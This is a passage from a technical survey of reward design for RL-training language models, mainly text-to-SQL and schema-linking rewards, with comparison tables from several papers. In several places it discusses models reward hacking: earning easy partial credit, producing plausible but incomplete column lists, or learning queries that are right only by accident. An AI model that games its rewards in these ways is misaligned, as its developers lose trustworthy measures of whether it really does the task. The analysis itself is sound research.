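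The strict scorer therefore missed about 92% of the correct answers. Choosing problems by that score would have produced a set of formatting failures. The score would also have been a misleading baseline, because a model could have gained 40 points just by learning to write "Answer:", without solving any more problems.

A more flexible scorer can be unfair too. After training, Fu checked a pattern-based answer extractor against about 340 answers read by hand. The extractor had scored models trained to imitate a teacher 19 to 30 points too low because their answers were terse. Another model's score fell to 6.9% on one test set because the extractor couldn't handle answers written as "Final answer: A. 5." Correcting such errors changed the ranking of the training methods, so Fu used a language model to judge full answers, with no information about which model had written them.

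This probably affects published results too. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) cites a review of seven reinforcement learning papers, most of which reported lower accuracy for the untrained models than the official figures. The review lists answer format and parsing among the causes.

A reported gain is therefore easier to interpret if the paper also scores the untrained model leniently or uses a version trained only on format as the baseline. Jumps from a very low starting score are especially suspect. In the GDPO experiment, the 1.5B model followed the required format in 4.7% of its outputs but got 17.9% of the tool calls right, and the version that never followed the format got 29.3% right.

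When an output goes straight to another program, the strict score still matters, because a record the program can't read is useless. But the strict score doesn't measure how much the model has improved at reading an image or choosing a tool.

### What constrained decoding guarantees

A developer can also enforce the format without training. At each step, constrained decoding blocks every token that would break the required grammar or schema, so the model can't leave out a required field or write text where the schema requires a number. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) describes this as a way to prevent malformed JSON, but treats consistency in meaning across fields as a separate requirement. A schema can require a contract's start and end dates without ensuring that the end date is later. No schema can establish whether a value is true, such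 as whether Maria Keller joined Novatec in March 2021.

Hu and Wu tried Outlines, a constrained decoding tool, on Qwen3-4B. All outputs parsed, but the content score was 79.5, compared with 80.0 after SFT and 84.5 after reinforcement learning. Generation was about six times slower in their setup.

Feng and colleagues tested six commercial models from OpenAI and Google on about 1,200 images, with both structured-output modes and ordinary prompts. Every model's field accuracy was 1.7 to 5.1 points lower with the structured mode. The mode raised GPT-4o's schema validity from 92.4% to 99.7% but lowered GPT-5's from 99.7% to 95.0%. Feng and colleagues don't explain why the structured modes fell short of 100%. A structured mode can still produce invalid output if the output reaches its length limit before the last bracket.

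Constrained decoding could also replace the format reward during training. If every sample fits the schema, all samples get the same format bonus, so only differences in content affect the advantages. Neither SO-Bench nor RL-Struct tested this.

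## Text-to-SQL: credit for matching parts of a query against credit for the right result

A program can check a JSON record only by comparing it with a reference. It can also run a database query and look at what comes back. SQL is the standard language for such queries, and text-to-SQL is the task of writing one from a question in plain language. Suppose someone asks a company's database for the name of its oldest employee. The reference query sorts the employees by age and returns the first name:

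`SELECT name FROM employees ORDER BY age DESC LIMIT 1`

One model gets a single word wrong, so its query returns the youngest employee:

`SELECT name FROM employees ORDER BY age ASC LIMIT 1`

Another model finds the highest age first and then looks up who has it:

`SELECT name FROM employees WHERE age = (SELECT MAX(age) FROM employees)`

This query is right unless two people tie for oldest. Execution accuracy, the usual test score for text-to-SQL, measures whether the model's query and the reference query return the same result when run. The alternative is to compare the queries part by part. Schema overlap is the Jaccard overlap between the tables and columns that the two queries use, and bigram overlap is the same measure for pairs of neighboring words and symbols.

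| Score | Youngest employee (wrong) | Highest age (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Schema overlap | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bigram overlap | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| Execution | 0 | 1 |

A reward based only on text can therefore favor the wrong query. *Sparks of Tabular Reasoning via Text2SQL Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a reward of $1/(x+1)$, where $x$ is the number of textual changes between the query and the reference, as counted by a language model. The wrong query is one change from the reference and gets 0.5, while the right one is eleven changes away, counting word by word, and gets 0.08. The paper calls this reward execution-based, but the formula uses only the text.

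### Partial credit on top of execution

Most researchers who use text overlap add it to an execution reward. Pourreza, Talaei and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-SQL*, argue that execution alone is too sparse, because a nearly correct query gets the same 0 as a hopeless one. Their reward has six terms:

$$r = 3\,\text{execution} + 2\,\text{judge} + \text{syntax} + \text{schema} + \text{bigrams} + \text{format}$$

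The syntax term is 1 if the query runs. The judge is another language model, which grades wrong queries from 0 to 1 against a list of rules, while correct queries get 1 automatically. The schema term is the Jaccard overlap, so superfluous tables and columns lower it. (*ReEx-SQL* (2025) divides by the number of tables and columns in the reference instead, so extra ones cost nothing in that term.)

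The query for the youngest employee gets between 3.64 and 5.64, depending on the judge, and the correct rewrite gets 8.15. Pourreza and colleagues chose the weights so that no wrong query could outscore a correct one. A correct query gets at least 6 and a wrong one at most 6, so a wrong query can at most tie. If correct queries didn't automatically receive the judge score, their minimum would fall to 4.

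Partial credit still affects groups in which every query is correct. Under an execution reward, every query in such a group gets the same score. With partial credit, a copy of the reference query gets 9 and the rewrite gets 8.15, so training pushes the model toward the reference's wording even though both queries return the right name.

The researchers added the terms one after another while training Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model for programming, with six samples per prompt. They tested it on the 1,534 development questions of BIRD, a benchmark built from realistic databases. Gemini 1.5 Pro first picked out the relevant parts of each database.

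| Training | Bigram overlap | Execution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1 | 58.7 |
| SFT | 59.5 | 61.5 |
| Execution reward | 57.6 | 62.3 |
| + syntax | 58.3 | 62.8 |
| + schema | 58.3 | 63.1 |
| + bigrams | 62.3 | 63.8 |
| + judge (all terms) | 61.2 | 64.0 |
| Judge only | 58.1 | 63.8 |

Each added reward term raised accuracy, but together they gained only 1.7 points over the execution reward, or about 26 questions, with each step adding four to ten. With one run per reward, the order of the steps is unreliable, and even the total gain could be partly luck, because a score near 63% on this many questions has a standard error of about 1.2 points. The bigram term raised bigram overlap by 3.9 points but accuracy by only 0.7, so the model mostly learned to write queries that look more like the reference.

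The judge alone did as well as execution combined with all three text terms. But if the judge-only run followed the paper's pseudocode, it also depended on execution, because a correct query gets a judge score of 1 only after a program has run it and compared the results.

### Execution almost alone

Two months later, researchers at the data company Snowflake argued for the opposite approach. Yao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1*, use a reward with three levels:

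$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the result matches the reference's} \\ 0.1 & \text{if the query runs but the result is wrong} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They warn that elaborate rewards encourage reward hacking. In their trials, finer-grained rewards brought no significant improvement and made the models "lazy", meaning the models earned easy partial rewards instead of writing correct queries. The paper gives no figures or examples for this.

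Their reward isn't purely sparse either, because the 0.1 acts as a format reward. As with the JSON rewards, its small size doesn't weaken it in a group without any correct query. But every wrong query that runs gets the same 0.1, whether it finds the youngest employee or lists every office in the building.

To compare the two approaches, Yao and colleagues trained a 14B model only on BIRD's training data and measured it against Reasoning-SQL's published scores. They report that their model scored 2.3 points higher on BIRD, 5.8 points higher on the older Spider benchmark, and 2.1 points higher on Spider-DK, a Spider variant that requires background knowledge.

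The BIRD figure is probably a mistake. The 64.21 they list for Reasoning-SQL matches a different experiment in that paper, in which an untrained 14B model was given examples of Reasoning-SQL's reasoning in its prompt. The trained 14B model scored 65.31, which cuts the lead to 1.2 points. The lead on Spider has a different explanation, which can be seen by including each paper's score for the untrained model.

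| Test | Reasoning-SQL, before and after | Execution reward, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 63.1 → 65.3 | 61.5 → 66.5 |
| Spider | 79.4 → 81.4 | 86.6 → 87.2 |
| Spider-DK | 71.4 → 73.0 | 73.6 → 75.1 |

On Spider, the untrained model scored seven points higher in the Snowflake paper, so the difference must come largely from the prompt or the test setup. The execution reward brought the larger gain on BIRD, the composite reward did so on Spider, and the gains on Spider-DK were about equal. The two teams also filtered the training data differently. The comparison shows that a model can learn well without the extra terms, but it can't establish that the simpler reward is better.

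### Grading the rows instead of the query

Partial credit can be based on the query's result instead of its text. In *Think2SQL*, Papicchio, Cagliero and colleagues (2025) run the model's query and score how close its result is to the reference result. The score is the average of cell precision, which falls if the result has extra columns; cell recall, which falls if it lacks required ones; and tuple cardinality, which compares the number of rows.

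In the paper's example, a query returns an unwanted surname column and omits a filter, so it also returns too many rows. Its precision is 0.5, its recall 1 and its cardinality score 0.4, for an average of 0.63, whereas an execution reward would give it 0. The correct rewrite in the employee example gets 1, however little it resembles the reference. The query for the youngest employee gets at least a third of the credit because it returns the correct number of rows, one, but this credit makes no difference if every query in the group returns one row.

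Papicchio and colleagues compared this reward with an execution reward in otherwise identical training. In each case, the reward being tested made up 85% of the total reward, and a format reward made up the rest. They repeated the comparison with models first trained by SFT on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1.

| Starting model | Before | Execution reward | Row-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 38.2 | 48.5 | 50.0 |
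| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 47.6 | 55.2 | 56.1 |
| 3B after SFT | 46.0 | 48.2 | 48.2 |
| 7B after SFT | 49.4 | 51.6 | 53.7 |

Grading the rows gave a higher percentage of correct answers on BIRD in three of the four comparisons and the same percentage in the fourth. The paper concludes that dense rewards are more effective, which fits the overall scores, but the gains are about as small as in Reasoning-SQL, and each model comes from one training run. On the 143 hardest questions, the execution reward did better in two of the four comparisons, by three and about five questions.

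The researchers also tried adding the execution reward to the row-based reward. They report that this worked less well but give no numbers. They argue that a correct query already gets the full row-based reward, so adding the execution reward only reduces the weight of the part that distinguishes between wrong answers.

SFT before reinforcement learning lowered the final BIRD score in every pair. A later version of the study, by Papicchio and colleagues (2026), also reports that SFT on another model's reasoning doesn't always help reinforcement learning.

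### Rewarding improvement between drafts

*Progress-SQL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for improving its query. During training, the model gets up to four attempts at each question. After a wrong attempt, a program compares the query with the reference query clause by clause and reports the differences, such as a missing GROUP BY clause. At test time, the model gets no such feedback and writes each query in a single attempt.

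The program measures closeness to the reference, $F$, as the average of bigram overlap and a structural score. The structural score is a weighted comparison of joins, filters, selected columns and other clauses. Sorting counts for only 6%, so the incorrect query, which returns the youngest employee, has a structural score of 0.94. The correct rewrite scores 0.74, before any deduction for its extra subquery. As in the first table, closeness to the reference ranks the incorrect query above the correct one.

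That matters less here because an attempt that returns the right result ends the exercise and earns a separate reward. For a first success at attempt $k$, the reward is

$$2\cdot 0.5^{\,k-1}$$

and the alignment term is

$$r_{\text{align}} = \begin{cases} \Delta & \text{if } \Delta > 0 \\ -0.25 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \Delta = F(\text{last attempt}) - F(\text{first attempt})$$

The reward includes 0.5 for correct format and another 0.5 if both the first and last queries run without errors. The ablation used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The scores come from a vote among eight sampled queries, except perhaps for the untrained model.

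| Version | BIRD | Spider |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 52.3 | 79.7 |
| Full reward | 64.3 | 87.1 |
| Without structural score | 61.6 | 85.5 |
| Without bigram overlap | 62.1 | 85.9 |
| Without credit for queries that run | 63.1 | 86.5 |
| One attempt, no alignment term | 61.2 | 84.8 |
| Same reward for late successes | 47.5 | 61.3 |

The single-attempt version, which gives 2 for a correct result and 0.5 each for running and for format, is close to Snowflake's reward. It scored 3.1 points lower on BIRD, but it also lost the feedback, which reveals part of the reference during training. The third and fourth rows are better evidence for partial credit, since those versions kept the feedback and lost only half of the alignment score. They scored 2.7 and 2.2 points lower.

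The last row shows that training with a reward for improvement left the model worse than before when the reward was not halved for each further attempt. Zhang and colleagues explain that the model came to rely on the feedback to repair its queries and neglected the first attempt, which is the only one that counts at test time.

A model whose first query is correct can't improve on it, so it receives the 0.25 penalty and a total reward of 2.75. A model that first writes a wrong query that runs and then corrects it gets $2 + \Delta$ with the halving, which is more than 2.75 only if the first query was very far from the reference. Without the halving, it gets $3 + \Delta$, which is always more than 2.75, however small the improvement.

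(Unlike the starting potential in reward shaping, the first draft is the model's own work, so the model can lower the starting point.)

### One untrained model, four scores

These papers use the same benchmarks, and three of them report final BIRD scores within half a point of each other for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Their scores for the untrained model differ much more.

| Paper | Before | After | Reward | Help at test time |
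|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pourreza and colleagues | 58.7 | 64.0 | Execution, text and judge | Gemini selects tables and columns |
| Yao and colleagues | 50.9 | 63.9 | Execution | None |
| Papicchio and colleagues | 47.6 | 56.1 | Rows | Relevant tables given |
| Zhang and colleagues | 52.3 | 64.3 | Execution and improvement | Vote among eight queries |

The untrained scores span 11 points, several times the effect of partial credit measured in any of these papers. Differences in how much help the model got with the database don't explain the spread, since the untrained model scored 64.0 when Pourreza and colleagues supplied the correct parts of each database, but 47.6 with the relevant tables in *Think2SQL*. Comparing gains instead of final scores is also unfair, because a low starting score may only reflect an unsuitable prompt. The Progress-SQL model scores 62.6 without voting.

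The headline results differ in even more ways. Reasoning-SQL's best BIRD test score, 72.8%, comes from a 14B model inside a larger system that also corrects queries and uses a second trained model to choose among candidates. On its own, the 14B model scores 65.3% on the development questions. Snowflake's 32B model reached 71.8% on the test set with a single query per question, but it started from OmniSQL, which had already gone through extensive SFT on SQL.

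Yao and colleagues show how much the training method, starting model and prompt matter. With the execution reward throughout, their 32B model's development score rose from 64.9 to 66.6 when they switched from batch training to continual interaction with the database. Starting from OmniSQL then raised it to 67.9, and a better prompt raised it to 70.5. The better prompt raised the score more than all the partial rewards in Reasoning-SQL did together. Voting added another 0.7 points.

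The data company Databricks later passed both with a verifiable reward. According to the survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), its 32B model reached 73.6% on the BIRD test set with one query per question and 75.7% with voting, using only BIRD's training data. So a simple reward doesn't prevent a high score. Whether partial credit would have raised it further is unknown, because that takes a comparison with everything else held constant. The comparisons of that kind in Reasoning-SQL and *Think2SQL* favor partial credit by up to about two points, and the evidence against it is a remark without numbers. (ACE-SQL, TRUST-SQL and DualSQL, which reward column selection separately, belong to the next section.)

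### The right rows from the wrong query

An execution reward has errors of its own. Suppose a third model sorts the employees by when they joined the company:

`SELECT name FROM employees ORDER BY hire_date LIMIT 1`

If the oldest employee has also been there longest, this query returns the right name and gets full credit. It will fail as soon as the company hires someone older. A correct query can also get no credit. If two employees share the highest age, the correct rewrite returns both names but the reference returns only one, so the execution reward is 0.

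Adding text overlap hardly helps with the accidental match. Under Reasoning-SQL's formula, the query by hiring date gets 8.05 and the correct rewrite 8.15.

A reference query that returns no rows is particularly easy to match, because any query whose filter excludes every row gives the same empty result. Yao and colleagues found many such queries in the training data and removed them, along with queries that took over five seconds to run. This cut about 1,400 examples from BIRD and 1,700 from Spider.

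Test-suite accuracy roughly indicates how common accidental matches are. It runs each query on several versions of the database with different contents and counts the query as correct only if it matches every time. Zhang and colleagues report both scores for 7B models on Spider's development questions. Their table includes their reproduction of SQL-R1, which other researchers trained with rewards for execution, length, syntax and format.

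| Model | One database | Several versions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 79.7 | 73.8 | 5.9 |
| OmniSQL-7B (SFT) | 85.8 | 81.0 | 4.8 |
| SQL-R1, reproduced | 81.8 | 67.6 | 14.2 |
| Progress-SQL, one attempt | 84.8 | 76.9 | 7.9 |
| Progress-SQL, full reward | 87.1 | 80.9 | 6.2 |

About 7% of the answers that count as correct for the full Progress-SQL model fail when the data changes. The most worrying case is SQL-R1, which gained two points over the untrained model on the original databases but lost six under the stricter test. We would expect this if training had reinforced queries that were right only by accident, although the result comes from a competing team's reproduction, which is not the best evidence.

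The single-attempt version of Progress-SQL, with its simple execution reward, also has a wider gap than the untrained model. With partial credit for resembling the reference query, the gap is almost the same as the untrained model's. A query with the reference's structure is more likely to work on other data, so text matching may have a benefit that ordinary execution accuracy understates. OmniSQL, which learned by copying reference queries, has the smallest gap. A developer could also address the problem directly by running the training queries on several versions of each database, though this requires more executions.

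### Errors that leave the reward unchanged

Muraleedharan Nair, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Blindness*, ask which kinds of mistake each reward can teach a model to avoid. For a reward $R$ and a type of error $e$, they define the sensitivity as

$$\text{RES}(R, e) = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{error present}] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{error absent}]\,\big|$$

which is the difference in average reward between queries with the error and queries without it. They prove that if the sensitivity is 0, both groups of queries have the same average advantage, so training has no systematic reason to make the error rarer. The error can still become rarer or more common along with something else that does affect the reward.

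Their example is the question "How many female students are enrolled?" One query joins an unnecessary courses table but still returns the right count, so an execution reward gives it 1. Another has the right structure but filters for "Female" when the database stores "F", so it gets 0, the same as a query that uses invented tables.

The first mistake, a needless join between students and their courses, may produce a wrong count on other data. The join normally returns one row per enrollment, so a plain count is right only if each student takes exactly one course. Some other errors don't affect the answer, such as a subquery that a simpler query could replace, and matter only for speed or readability.

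By the paper's analysis, each family of rewards has its own weak spots:

| Reward | Errors with little or no effect on it |
|---|---|
| Execution | Anything that leaves the result unchanged |
| Bigram overlap | Wrong join conditions, which differ from right ones in a few words |
| Schema overlap | Ignoring a hint that came with the question |
| Matching the query's structure | Ignoring a hint that came with the question |

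(Progress-SQL's structural score has a similar gap, because it replaces text and numbers with placeholders before comparing. "Female" and "F" look identical to it, and only the bigram half of the score registers the difference.)

The measurements are less solid than the theorem. Muraleedharan Nair and colleagues estimated sensitivities from published error counts for four systems on BIRD. All four prompt Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and none used reinforcement learning. They estimate that an execution reward has a sensitivity of 0.52 to filter errors, 0.31 to join errors and 0.08 to structural errors. A composite reward like Reasoning-SQL's is only slightly more sensitive to these three, at 0.55, 0.34 and 0.10. The gain is larger for wrong tables and columns, where the execution reward's sensitivity is 0.35 and the composite's is 0.48.

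Their own proposal adds automatic error detectors to the execution reward and scores 0.73 to 0.87. But the estimate for that reward is just the detectors' precision, so the figures aren't comparable. The detectors also vary in quality. On the most accurate of the four systems, nearly half of the joins that one detector flagged as needlessly complicated were in queries that returned correct results.

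The training experiment was a simulation in which GRPO adjusted two error probabilities, with no language model involved. Filter errors started at 30% and join errors at 20%. When join errors never changed the result, an execution reward left them at 20% after 2,000 steps, while filter errors fell to 0.4%. When 30% of join errors changed the result, the execution reward alone reduced the join error rate to 5.4% within 500 steps, compared with 2.1% when the reward also penalized join errors directly. The rate was 3.3% when the penalty relied on detectors that wrongly flagged 20% of clean queries and missed 10% of faulty ones.

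These results illustrate the theorem under its own assumptions, in particular that the two errors occur independently. In a language model, fixing one kind of mistake may well affect another. The paper's time estimates for 400,000 reward calculations are more immediately useful: 5.5 hours for execution alone, 8.9 hours for execution with detectors that only query the database, and 64 hours for the full set, which also calls a language model.

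## Choosing database columns: a case where the sparse reward did better

To write an SQL query, a model has to find the right columns in a database that may have hundreds. Many systems therefore split the task into two steps. The model first reads the whole database schema and lists the columns it expects to need, which is known as schema linking, and then writes the query from those columns alone. Chen, Jian and colleagues (2026) found in *ACE-SQL* that giving models only the reference query's columns, instead of the full schema, raised accuracy on the BIRD benchmark by up to 15.4 points.

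In ACE-SQL's comparison, a sparse reward did better than partial credit for choosing columns, even though the task looks ideal for partial credit because a program can easily count the right and wrong columns. The direct comparisons of rewards on whole queries slightly favored partial credit.

### A target taken from successful queries

Chen, Jian and colleagues use one Qwen3-8B model for both steps, with different prompts. SFT on 14,184 examples teaches it the basics, and GRPO on 2,913 questions follows. Each round of GRPO goes like this:

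1. The model lists columns eight times, and a majority vote combines the lists into one.
2. The model writes eight queries, seeing only the columns that won the vote.
3. A program runs the queries and records the set of columns that each correct query used.
4. The program halves its counts from earlier rounds and adds the new ones. The set with the highest count becomes the target.

The column lists get an exact-match reward against this target, and the queries get an execution reward. Successful outputs of either kind lose up to 0.5 if they run past 512 tokens.

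Different queries can often answer the same question correctly, so rewarding only the reference query's columns would be simpler but could give correct choices a low score. When models saw the full schema, between 19% and 42% of their correct queries used columns outside the reference, depending on difficulty. One BIRD question asks which molecule a given chemical bond belongs to. The reference query goes through a table of atoms and a table of connections between them, while ACE-SQL's shorter query reads the answer directly from the table of bonds. The two queries share no columns, so an F1 reward based on the reference would give ACE-SQL's columns 0.

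The model can also reach the target. It writes its queries using only the columns that won the vote, so the sets it adds to the count can contain only those columns. In effect, the reward trains the model to list the columns it will later use.

The choice of target made little difference overall. With the reference columns as a fixed target and the same exact-match rule, accuracy on BIRD was only 0.6 points lower, though it was 4.1 points lower on the hardest questions.

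### The graded alternative

Chen, Jian and colleagues also trained a version with a graded reward for the column lists. It uses the pool, the collection of all column sets that have led to a correct query for the question. For a list $C$, the reward is

$$r = \max_{S \in \text{pool}} \frac{|C \cap S|}{|S|} - 0.5\cdot\frac{|C \setminus U|}{|C|}$$

where $U$ contains every column that appears in any set in the pool. The first term is the recall of the successful set that the list covers best. The second penalizes only columns that no successful query has ever used.

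| Version | Accuracy of the whole pipeline | Column-selection ability |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 54.2 | 53.1 |
| After SFT | 63.6 | 61.5 |
| SFT, then graded reward | 62.1 | 62.3 |
| SFT, then exact match | 65.3 | 64.2 |

The researchers measured column selection by passing the selected columns to another model, OmniSQL-7B, and counting its correct queries. Training with the exact-match reward raised this score by 2.7 points, while training with the graded reward raised it by 0.8. The graded reward also lowered the whole pipeline's score by 1.5 points. The two trained pipelines differed by 3.2 points, or about 49 questions. Each had only one training run, so luck could account for some of that gap, though probably not all of it.

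The bond question shows what the formula allows. Suppose the pool contains both routes and the short route is the target. The table omits the length penalty.

| Columns listed | Enough for a correct query? | Exact match | Graded reward | F1 against the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two on the short route | Yes | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| All six from both routes | Yes | 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| The short route and one column no query has used | Yes | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
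| Three of the four on the long route | No | 0 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

The graded reward gives the same score to a clean list and a mixture of both routes, and it gives most of the credit to a list that can't produce the answer. Still, it ranks these four lists more sensibly than F1 against the reference, which ranks the useless list first.

The two rewards differ in more than density. Exact match rewards only the most frequent set, while the graded reward accepts any set in the pool. Halving a count never brings it to zero, so under the printed formula a set that worked once stays in the pool permanently. The graded formula also has no length penalty. A cleaner comparison would have graded overlap with the exact-match target and applied the same length penalty. The researchers tested only one graded formula, on one model, with a target that changes during training.

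The conditions also suited a sparse reward. SFT had already taught the model to select columns, and the researchers kept only questions for which 2 to 14 of 16 sampled queries were correct. This filter removed the questions most likely to produce zero-variance groups, though the researchers don't report how often the model matched the target exactly at the start.

### Why a missing column costs more than a spare one

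A model that writes queries can ignore a column it doesn't need, but it can't use one it doesn't know about unless it guesses the name. Glass, Eyceoz and colleagues (2025), in *Extractive Schema Linking for Text-to-SQL*, measured both kinds of error on the Spider benchmark and three of its variants. When the selected columns lacked one that the reference query used, only 16% to 39% of the final queries were correct, compared with over 70% overall. Spare columns did much less damage. On Spider's development questions, a model that received exactly the right columns reached 84.0%, and one that received the entire schema still reached 78.7%. (The questions with missing columns were few and may have been harder than average.)

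F1 hardly reflects this difference, just as in crowded scenes. If a query needs ten columns, leaving one out gives an F1 of 0.947 and adding a spare one gives 0.952. The more general version of F1 can give recall extra weight through its parameter $\beta$:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,TP}{(1+\beta^2)\,TP + \beta^2 FN + FP}$$

With $\beta = 6$, a missing column counts 36 times as much as an extra one. The list with a missing column now scores 0.902, and the list with an extra one scores 0.997.

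Glass and colleagues' selector gives each column a probability. They lowered the threshold for including a column from 50% to about 0.2% in steps, and checked which score rose and fell with the accuracy of the final queries. The average rank correlation with accuracy was +0.91 for $F_6$ and −0.62 for F1, so within this range, choosing the threshold with the best F1 tended to make the queries less accurate. Accuracy was about the same at thresholds of 5% and 2%, whereas the half-F1 rule would put the threshold near 45% for a selector with an F1 of 0.9.

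*SchemaGraphSQL* (Safdarian, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern with whole tables. One version of the system selected tables with an F1 of 92.9 and a recall of 95.1. Another had a lower F1, 90.7, but a slightly higher recall, 95.7. All four models that wrote queries from these tables scored 1.1 to 1.4 points higher on BIRD with the second version.

### Rewards that put recall first

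ACE-SQL's graded formula gives recall somewhat more weight than precision. Leaving out one of $n$ needed columns lowers the reward by $1/n$, while adding an unused column to a complete list lowers it by $0.5/(n+1)$, or about half as much. But when ten columns are needed, a list with nine of them still gets 0.9, slightly more than the 0.885 for a complete list with three unused columns.

Jian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST-SQL*, avoid this by paying nothing for an incomplete list. Their model doesn't see the schema at all. It explores the database with queries of its own, proposes a set of tables and columns, and then writes the final query. They compared three rewards for the proposal:

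| Reward for the proposed columns | Accuracy on BIRD | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the reference | 52.7 | 6.71 |
| Exact match, only if the final query is correct | 64.5 | 5.64 |
| All needed columns required, then graded by precision, only if the final query is correct | 64.0 | 5.03 |

Jian and colleagues use the sparse reward in the second row as their default. It beat the graded one by half a point, or about eight questions, which is too small to mean much for single runs. The exact-match reward scored nearly 12 points higher when it was gated on the final query. Without the gate, it did worse than training with no column reward, which reached 60.9%. They conclude that tying the reward to execution matters more than its density, and their figures support that, although they didn't test a graded reward without the gate.

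ACE-SQL's exact-match reward also depends indirectly on execution, because its target comes from queries that worked. So the evidence for a sparse column reward comes from versions that already include information from the end task. The two papers also aren't independent, since Ai Jian is a lead author of both.

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *DualSQL*, use tiers instead of a gate:

| Proposed schema | Reward |
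|---|---|
| Exactly the reference tables and columns | 1 |
| Everything in the reference, plus extras | 0.9, less a penalty for very low precision |
| All the reference tables, but some columns missing | 0.7, less the same penalty |
| Anything else | Half the F1 |

The penalty starts only when precision falls below 20%, so if the reference has ten items, a list of 50 that includes them all still gets 0.9. The third tier is just as lenient about missing columns, because a list with all the right tables gets 0.7 whether it lacks one column or most of them.

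We can compare these rewards by how likely it must be that a doubtful column is needed before listing it raises the expected reward. The next table assumes the model already has nine columns, all needed, and is unsure only about a tenth column. A gate on the final query could change these figures.

| Reward | Probability above which listing the column pays |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 50% |
| F1 | 50% |
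| ACE-SQL's graded reward | 33% |
| DualSQL's tiers | 25% |
| TRUST-SQL's graded reward | 17% |
| $F_6$ | 3% |

Only $F_6$ comes close to the thresholds that worked for Glass and colleagues, and none of these systems trained with it. Yet ACE-SQL got its best result from exact match, which penalizes missing and extra columns equally. This may be partly because its query writer trains on the selected columns and can adapt to the ones the selector tends to leave out.

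DualSQL's model didn't select especially many extra columns either. Its 8-billion-parameter version reached a precision of 93.1% and a recall of 90.0%, and it found every reference item for only 65.8% of the questions. But it can look up missing columns while it writes the query, and in a manual check only 15.3% of its errors came from poor column selection. When a model can recover missing columns at the query-writing step, leaving one out earlier does less harm than Glass and colleagues' figures suggest. Chen, Gan and colleagues didn't compare their tiers with any other column reward.

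### Did incomplete lists cause the loss?

Chen, Jian and colleagues offer two explanations for why their graded reward failed. One is reward hacking, in which the model learns to produce plausible but incomplete lists. Suppose a question needs ten columns and the model samples eight lists, none with extra columns. One list has all ten needed columns, three have nine and four have five.

| List | Advantage from the graded reward | Advantage from exact match |
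|---|---|---|
| All ten columns | +1.34 | +2.65 |
| Nine columns | +0.87 | −0.38 |
| Five columns | −0.99 | −0.38 |

The graded reward makes the nine-column lists more likely, although none of them is complete. This may be temporary, because once the five-column lists have disappeared, rewards of 1 and 0.9 lead to the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. The model could get stuck only if it no longer sampled any complete lists.

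The researchers don't report recall for either version, so it's unknown whether the lists were less complete. Column selection improved with the graded reward, but less than with exact match. Incomplete lists might explain that smaller gain, but they can't easily explain why OmniSQL-7B's pipeline got worse while its column lists got better. The model must have become worse at writing queries, or at least at writing them from its own lists.

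### A dense and a sparse reward in one model

The other explanation is that a graded reward for column lists could hurt the second step, query writing. Both steps share the same weights, and every update combines their gradients. With a graded reward, the column lists produce a signal for more questions than the queries do, so the column gradient could dominate the updates.

With the graded reward, the column gradient was about twice as large as the query gradient for much of the middle and late part of training. That fits the explanation, but the paper doesn't report this ratio for exact match, and it might have been similar. Gradients can also differ greatly between tasks for other reasons. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, used GRPO to train each model on several tasks together and found gradients up to 5.7 times as large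 for basic arithmetic as for harder mathematics. Larger advantages went with larger gradients within a task, which supports the idea that a denser signal could enlarge gradients. But neither the size of the advantages nor the rewards explained the differences between tasks.

The two steps also interfere when both rewards are sparse. ACE-SQL uses PCGrad, which removes the part of each gradient that works against the other but doesn't make the gradients equal in size. When the researchers trained with exact match but without PCGrad, accuracy fell to 63.2%, slightly below the SFT model, and both column selection and query writing got worse.

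*TRUST-SQL* has better evidence that too strong a column signal does harm. Jian and colleagues compute separate advantages for the proposed columns and the final query, and apply the column advantage only to the tokens up to the proposal. Raising the weight on the column part from 0.25 to 0.375 lowered accuracy from 64.5% to 54.2%, and the model spent more turns exploring. Summing the column and query rewards gave 58.7%, less than the 60.9% without any column reward. Every run with a column reward used the sparse version, so even a sparse column signal can come at the expense of query writing.

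A graded column reward can also work well when the model has no second task. In *Schema-R1*, Wen, Pan and Sun (2025) trained small models only to select tables and columns. Their reward subtracts the share of wrong picks from the share of reference items found, much like ACE-SQL's graded formula, and they didn't try a sparse reward. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, column recall rose from 54.5% to 81.9%, and the share of exactly correct column lists rose from 19.4% to 38.2%.

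DualSQL's results are evidence that mixing a dense and a sparse reward is not harmful in itself. One model learns both to select columns, with tiered credit, and to write queries, with an almost purely right-or-wrong reward. The jointly trained 8B model selected columns slightly better than one trained only on columns. Given the correct columns, it also wrote correct queries for 76.5% of BIRD's questions, compared with 75.7% for a model trained only on queries. Chen, Gan and colleagues found joint training unstable at first, but they traced the collapses to malformed outputs and fixed them with strict format checks.

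Chen, Jian and colleagues could have tested the explanation directly by keeping the graded reward and halving the weight of the column gradient. If the pipeline had recovered, the size of the gradient would have been the problem; otherwise, the reward formula would have been the more likely cause.

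## Orderings, puzzles and routes: when only a complete solution counts

A model that writes queries can sometimes work around a missing column, but a maze route with one wrong turn never reaches the exit. Suppose the shortest way out takes 20 moves. One model gets the first 17 right, then fails by walking into a dead end. Another goes wrong at the third move and also fails, even though it ends up beside the exit with only a wall in between.

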